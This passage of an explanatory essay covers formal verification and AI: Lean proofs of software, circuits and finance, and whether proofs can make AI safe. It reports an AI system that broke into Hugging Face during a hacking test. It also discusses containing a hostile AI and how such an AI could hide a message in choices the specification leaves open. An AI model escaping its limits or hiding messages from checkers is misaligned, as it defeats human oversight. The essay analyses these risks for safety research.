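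The theorem doesn't rule out a prover that sometimes fails to reach an answer. It also hardly limits verified generation, in which a model produces a program and a proof together, because the model doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it can't prove one version correct, it can write another that is easier to reason about. Cook said that many practical questions about systems belong to classes of problem that are intractable or undecidable in general, and that his tools "eat those problems up for lunch".

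Hong went too far when she told Latent Space that "anything that can be specified can be proven". People can specify things that no program can do. Kurt Gödel also showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

### Proofs about working software

Amazon's cloud business has used proofs for years without an AI mathematician. Cook said it had applied them to cryptography, storage, virtualization (which lets customers share machines safely) and the software that interprets access policies. He said financial companies had moved much larger workloads to Amazon once they understood what it had proved. Amazon also used Lean to verify Cedar, its engine for deciding who may do what.

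Such proofs come with caveats. Galois, a company that applies formal methods for industry, worked on the proofs for Amazon's cryptographic library LibCrypto. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what those proofs mean. According to the article, as such news spreads inside a client's company, engineers simplify the caveats, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs.

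The article also suggests that cheaper proofs may not find buyers everywhere, because many developers have already accounted for the cost of bugs and would rather spend money on new features or staff. One maker of high-assurance systems even told Galois that reliability did not win or lose it sales. Hong told McIlwain that she saw an "endless market". Cheaper proofs would enlarge the market, but it would still be limited to customers who want what the proofs guarantee.

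Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean team, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original. The proof did not cover larger data, but by June 2026 the Lean project was presenting a version of the theorem in which the user chooses the size limit.

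That theorem also has a gap in its specification. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both leave their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem alone does not guarantee that the compressed file is smaller or that other zlib programs can read it, so ordinary tests still matter. It also covers only files made by the library's own compressor, whereas an attacker would send a file that no legitimate compressor produced.

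In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, went looking for such files. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and told it to attack the library. kirancodes' *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that Claude found no memory errors in the verified code in about 105 million runs on mutated inputs. Claude did find two bugs outside that code.

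One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far past the end of them. Every Lean program that stores bytes in this way relies on that code.

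A clean result over 105 million runs is impressive for a compression library, since memory errors have turned up in the original zlib for decades. But people run the whole program, including its archive reader and runtime, and a crash that starts outside the proved code affects them just as much.

### Circuits

Hong considers hardware the most promising early market. She told McIlwain that checking a chip takes three to four times as much time and as many people as designing it. Widely used tools search automatically for a way to make a circuit break its specification. This search is difficult because the number of states a circuit can be in doubles with every bit of memory, reaching about 10^30 with 100 bits.

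Some circuits are designed to send a signal after a very long count, such as a trillion clock ticks. A tool that follows such a circuit tick by tick can't finish in a practical amount of time, so engineers may shrink the counter to 16 ticks and check that version. Hong said the tools can't run on their own because they need this sort of "handholding". A proof by induction doesn't have to follow every tick. It needs to show only that the count starts out right and that if it is right at one tick, it is right at the next. Existing tools use induction too, but they often need a person to supply an intermediate fact that makes the proof work, and an AI prover could propose that fact instead.

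Hong said that Axiom's prover had verified circuits that a standard formal checker could not. She added that this was "a small local part of the circuit", not an entire chip. She did not name the circuit or the checker, or say how long each tool had run, so outsiders can't judge how large the advantage is.

Others are pursuing the same approach. *Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for automatically translating chip designs into Lean and generating theorems about them, which otherwise takes a lot of manual work. *Towards Verifying Correctness and Timing Properties for Out-of-Order Machines* (Nwabueze, 2026), from MIT, uses the proof assistant Rocq to prove timing-security properties of circuits. These properties matter because an attacker can sometimes learn a secret from how long a processor takes to run a computation. This work makes Hong's direction more credible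 but does not test her claim about Axiom's prover.

Hong said that the circuit proof took hundreds of lines of Lean, while most of AxiomProver's Putnam proofs took thousands. She also said that Axiom might have been able to serve this customer without doing well on the Putnam. This weakens the link between hardware verification and advanced mathematics. If many useful hardware proofs are this short, customers will care more about whether a system can translate real designs and state the right properties than whether it can prove deep theorems.

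### Finance

Hong once worked at the trading firm XTX Markets, and on the October panel she imagined traders discussing ideas with AI mathematicians that are "bound to be correct". These AI mathematicians would be correct about what follows from their assumptions, but a trader also needs the assumptions to be true.

Spreading money across investments shows the difference. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among n shares. Each share's return has standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely it varies, and each pair has correlation ρ, a measure of how far they move together. The standard deviation of the whole fund's return is then

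σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 100 shares and σ at 20 percent, the fund's standard deviation is 2 percent if the shares move independently (ρ = 0) and about 11 percent if ρ is 0.3. Lean can verify the formula for every n, but it can't determine what ρ will be next year. Correlations also tend to rise in a crash, when low correlations would help the fund most.

Proof is more useful for financial software, where the rules are explicit. A bank could prove that its trading system never exceeds a set limit, or that transfers between accounts never create money. Hong told McIlwain it was "shocking" how many people were using AXLE to verify things in blockchain. Programs that hold and pay out money on a blockchain suit proof because their code determines who gets paid. But some of them rely on a price from an outside source, and if that price is wrong, a program can meet its specification and still pay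 the wrong person.

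## Whether formal proof can make AI systems safe

A proof can be about something an AI system makes, such as a theorem or a program, or about how the system itself will behave. Suppose a model writes a sorting program and proves that the program always sorts correctly. The proof gives people good reason to use the program, but it doesn't show whether the model will delete their files the next time it works on their computer.

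### What Hong has said about AI risk

Hong's claims are about the outputs of AI systems. TBPN Digest's *Axiom Math raises $200M to build mathematical superintelligence using formal verification* (2026), a summary of an interview she gave that March, reports that she contrasted her approach with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Verified AI lets people trust an output without understanding how the network produced it. According to the summary, Axiom is betting that people and AI agents can build on each other's work "without solving interpretability", though that is the digest's wording and may not be Hong's.

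She came closer to the subject of safety when she told Latent Space about an AI agent that might text something bad to her professor. She said this was "probably still not" a problem for formal verification, and that the user could limit what the agent is able to do. This is sensible, because an agent without access to messages can't send any. Proof can still help by verifying the software that enforces such limits. Amazon's verified engine Cedar does a similar job.

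Hong also said in that interview that her interest in verification does not come from distrust of technology. She expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, to happen anyway, and wants formal verification to be part of it. When a host asked about training models to write elegant proofs, she said it "feels like an alignment problem", because humans decide what is elegant. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Hong did not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate it in that interview or in her interview with Thought Economics.

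### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want to prove that an AI system will not cause harm. Their best argument is that a proof checker does not have to be as intelligent as the system it guards against. A very intelligent AI might talk a human examiner into a mistake or find a case that the tests missed. But if the rules of logic are sound and the checker applies them correctly, even such an AI can't derive a false conclusion from true assumptions. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for building on such proofs.

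*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a dam. The world model is that rivers and rain raise the water by at most 2 metres an hour, and that a fully open gate lowers it by at least 2 metres an hour. So

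level after an hour = level before + inflow − outflow

Under the specification, the level must not exceed 10 metres at the end of any hour. To meet it, the engineers add a rule that overrides the AI: if the level is above 8 metres when an hour begins, the gate stays fully open for that hour.

If the level starts the hour at 8 metres or less, it can rise by at most 2 metres, so it ends at 10 or less. If it starts between 8 and 10, the open gate removes at least as much water as flows in, so the level doesn't rise. By induction, a reservoir that starts at or below 10 metres will also end every hour at or below 10 metres.

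This proof works for any AI, even a hostile one, because it depends only on the overriding rule. However, the verifier would accept the proof despite two remaining risks. A storm that adds 3 metres in an hour could still send water over the dam, and a fully open gate might flood the village downstream, which the specification leaves out.

### Whether the model matches the world

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised this objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to search for inputs that break their code, and he likes formal verification. But he argued that with a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. Dickson's *Limitations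 on Formal Verification for AI Safety* also objects that proofs apply to the physical world only through such models.

Hatfield-Dodds's example was a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines which make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He called this "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does. Engineers could prove the weaker property that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, because this is an ordinary fact about a program. That would be useful, but it would not stop somebody from making a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

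Dalrymple answered the general objection in a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He said good engineering designs are often too complicated to understand, but good scientific theories are short. He thinks scientists already have the right theories at the scale of power grids and factories, because physicists have tested them at energies and distances far beyond those that affect infrastructure. He imagined thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists checking a formal version of this knowledge with AI assistance.

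He also said that a world model does not have to predict events. His example of a useful question was whether somebody can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. Likewise, the dam's engineers need only an upper limit on how fast the water can rise, not a forecast of the rain.

This makes the task easier, but the limit still has to come from evidence. Suppose no storm in the past 100 years has raised the water by more than 2 metres in an hour. If the chance of a larger rise were 3 percent a year, a century without one would happen about 5 percent of the time. So the record alone can't show that the risk is one in a million, and the engineers would need a physical argument about how much rain can fall. Dalrymple's reply is therefore strongest where well-tested physics determines what happens, as in a power grid, and much weaker for biology and for systems that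 depend on how people react.

### Proofs about the neural network itself

The dam's engineers could ignore the AI's inner workings because a simple rule was enough. No such rule exists for many things people want from AI, such as honest advice. A proof that a model always gives honest advice would have to account for its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

Hatfield-Dodds called a model's weights "completely intractable to reason about", even when there are only a few billion. He added that a proof can't treat them as ordinary real numbers, because computers round. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0. A theorem that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore be false for the model that runs on a computer.

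In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. They then proved that the networks were right at least a certain share of the time.

The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. Each list has four numbers, and each number has 64 possible values, so there are 64^4 lists, or about 17 million, which a computer can handle. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs, using their understanding of how the network worked to cover many lists at once. They found that shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding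 gave stronger guarantees.

Even on this toy problem, the computation required by the best proofs grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. That growth would be manageable by itself, since a width of 10,000 gives 10^12 steps, which a modern AI chip performs in less than a second. The harder problem is that any simplified account of a network leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. A thousand errors of 0.001 typically add up to about 0.03 if they point in random directions, but they add up to 1 in the worst case, and a proof that can't rule this out may guarantee nothing useful. Large models have many layers in which such errors can build up, and nobody understands most of what those layers do.

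Hong's choice to check a model's outputs rather than its internals looks wise in this light. Dalrymple largely avoids the problem too. He wants a large, untrusted model to design small networks that each do one job, so that people can check what they do. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, doubted that anyone can prove much about even a small network. Dalrymple's better example was a network that proposes a solution to a physics equation. Nobody has to understand that network, because a separate calculation can measure how far its answer is from satisfying the equation.

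### How Dalrymple changed his mind

Dalrymple wrote the first version of his plan in 2022 and estimated that it would take five to ten years. He later directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. By July 2026 he had left that post, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that his original plan was no longer feasible.

Dalrymple's reasons were mostly political. The plan assumed that every country and company with enough computing power would agree to use AI only in ways they could prove safe. But in late 2025 Reuters reported that China had a huge project to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Dalrymple argued that if China's leaders believe they can catch up, they have little reason to accept a slowdown. He also expected useful modelling tools only at the end of 2027, and said the plan would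 have needed them already to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

He still thinks the method could work technically. He now expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be well aligned, and he wants the aligned ones to form a coalition against the rogues. The aligned systems would use proofs to check each other's work. One AI could give another a program with a proof that attackers can't break into it, and the second AI could use the program without having to trust the first.

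But the members also need to know which AIs to admit. An AI can pass along sound software without having good intentions, and a proof about its intentions would run into the problems with weights. Dalrymple relies instead on his own judgement, formed by questioning each new generation of models, that they are becoming wise as well as intelligent. According to the interview's title, he now puts the chance of doom at 5 percent. His optimism is about how training has turned out, so it is not evidence that proofs have made AI safer. Claude Fable 5, which wrote the episode's introduction, raised the concern that a model that had only learned what wise people like to hear would give the same answers.

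### Accepting only proved answers

A more modest plan, close to what Hong already does, is to keep a powerful AI in a secure container, give it precise problems, and release an answer only if it comes with a proof that a checker accepts. Dalrymple compares the AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a well-built vessel.

Hong's verified generation uses the same check under looser rules. She told Latent Space that Axiom wanted a "right of first refusal" on all AI-generated code, meaning that users choose whether to verify it. She also imagined a coding model such as Claude calling Axiom for one part of a large program. Axiom would return a verified part or reply that the problem was still too hard. In that case, the user could presumably carry on with unverified code, which the safety plan would require to stay in the container.

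People would still have to check the questions while the verifier checks the answers, a division of labour described in Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work this can save. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A person can check a Lean version of that statement and its definitions without reading Anthropic's 13 million lines of proof.

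Formal proof saves people less checking in software. Hong estimated that each line of code may need about 20 lines of proof, which nobody would have to read. But people would have to check the specification, and one for a flight control system is far longer than the statement of Fermat's theorem. Miranda is hopeful about how much specifications can cover, arguing that mathematics could express most of what people care about, even love. Perhaps it could, but Miranda doesn't offer a mathematical statement of love, and oversight requires one that somebody can read and recognise as right.

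A hostile AI could also use choices that the specification leaves open to hide a message. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where either of two instructions would meet the specification. By choosing between them, the AI could hide 1,000 bits, enough for a 125-character message, in a program with a valid proof. Dalrymple proposes asking only questions with a single right answer. To get a design for a protective mask, he would add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was best. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it. He estimates that tasks of this sort produce 5 to 12 percent of GDP.

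Within those limits, the plan deals with some serious dangers. It would stop an AI from passing off a false theorem as true, or from slipping a flaw into a program that the specification rules out. Verified software would also give rogue AIs fewer weaknesses to exploit, and Dalrymple considers cyberattacks the kind of attack people can best defend against. All of this assumes the checker has no soundness bugs that the AI can find.

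Checking an AI's final answer does not control what the AI does while it works. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes a system using OpenAI's models that, during a test of its hacking skills, found a security loophole and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A correct, fully proved answer at the end of the test would not have undone the break-in. Only a better container could have prevented it. Proofs can make a container's software more reliable, but they don't cover an access point that somebody left open or a signal that the formal model of the software omits, such as how much power a chip draws.

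Persuasion is harder to contain because it works on people outside the container. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warned that an AI could cause harm without defeating a security system. According to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said it could persuade somebody to act on its behalf. A container that releases only mathematical answers gives an AI little chance to do this. But most people use AI for conversation and advice, and nobody has a formal definition that separates manipulation from a good argument.

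Proof does not prevent misuse either. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so it will accept a valid proof that a program steals passwords. Controls on who can use a model matter more for preventing misuse. Dalrymple thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations.

Hatfield-Dodds doubted that people would limit themselves to formally verified tools. Machine learning does some jobs better than any explicit program, and a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out. Dalrymple himself estimated that questions with unique answers can't cover the work that produces at least 88 percent of GDP. A company that limited its AI to such questions would lose most of that market to competitors that didn't, so the plan would need the kind of international agreement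 that he no longer expects.
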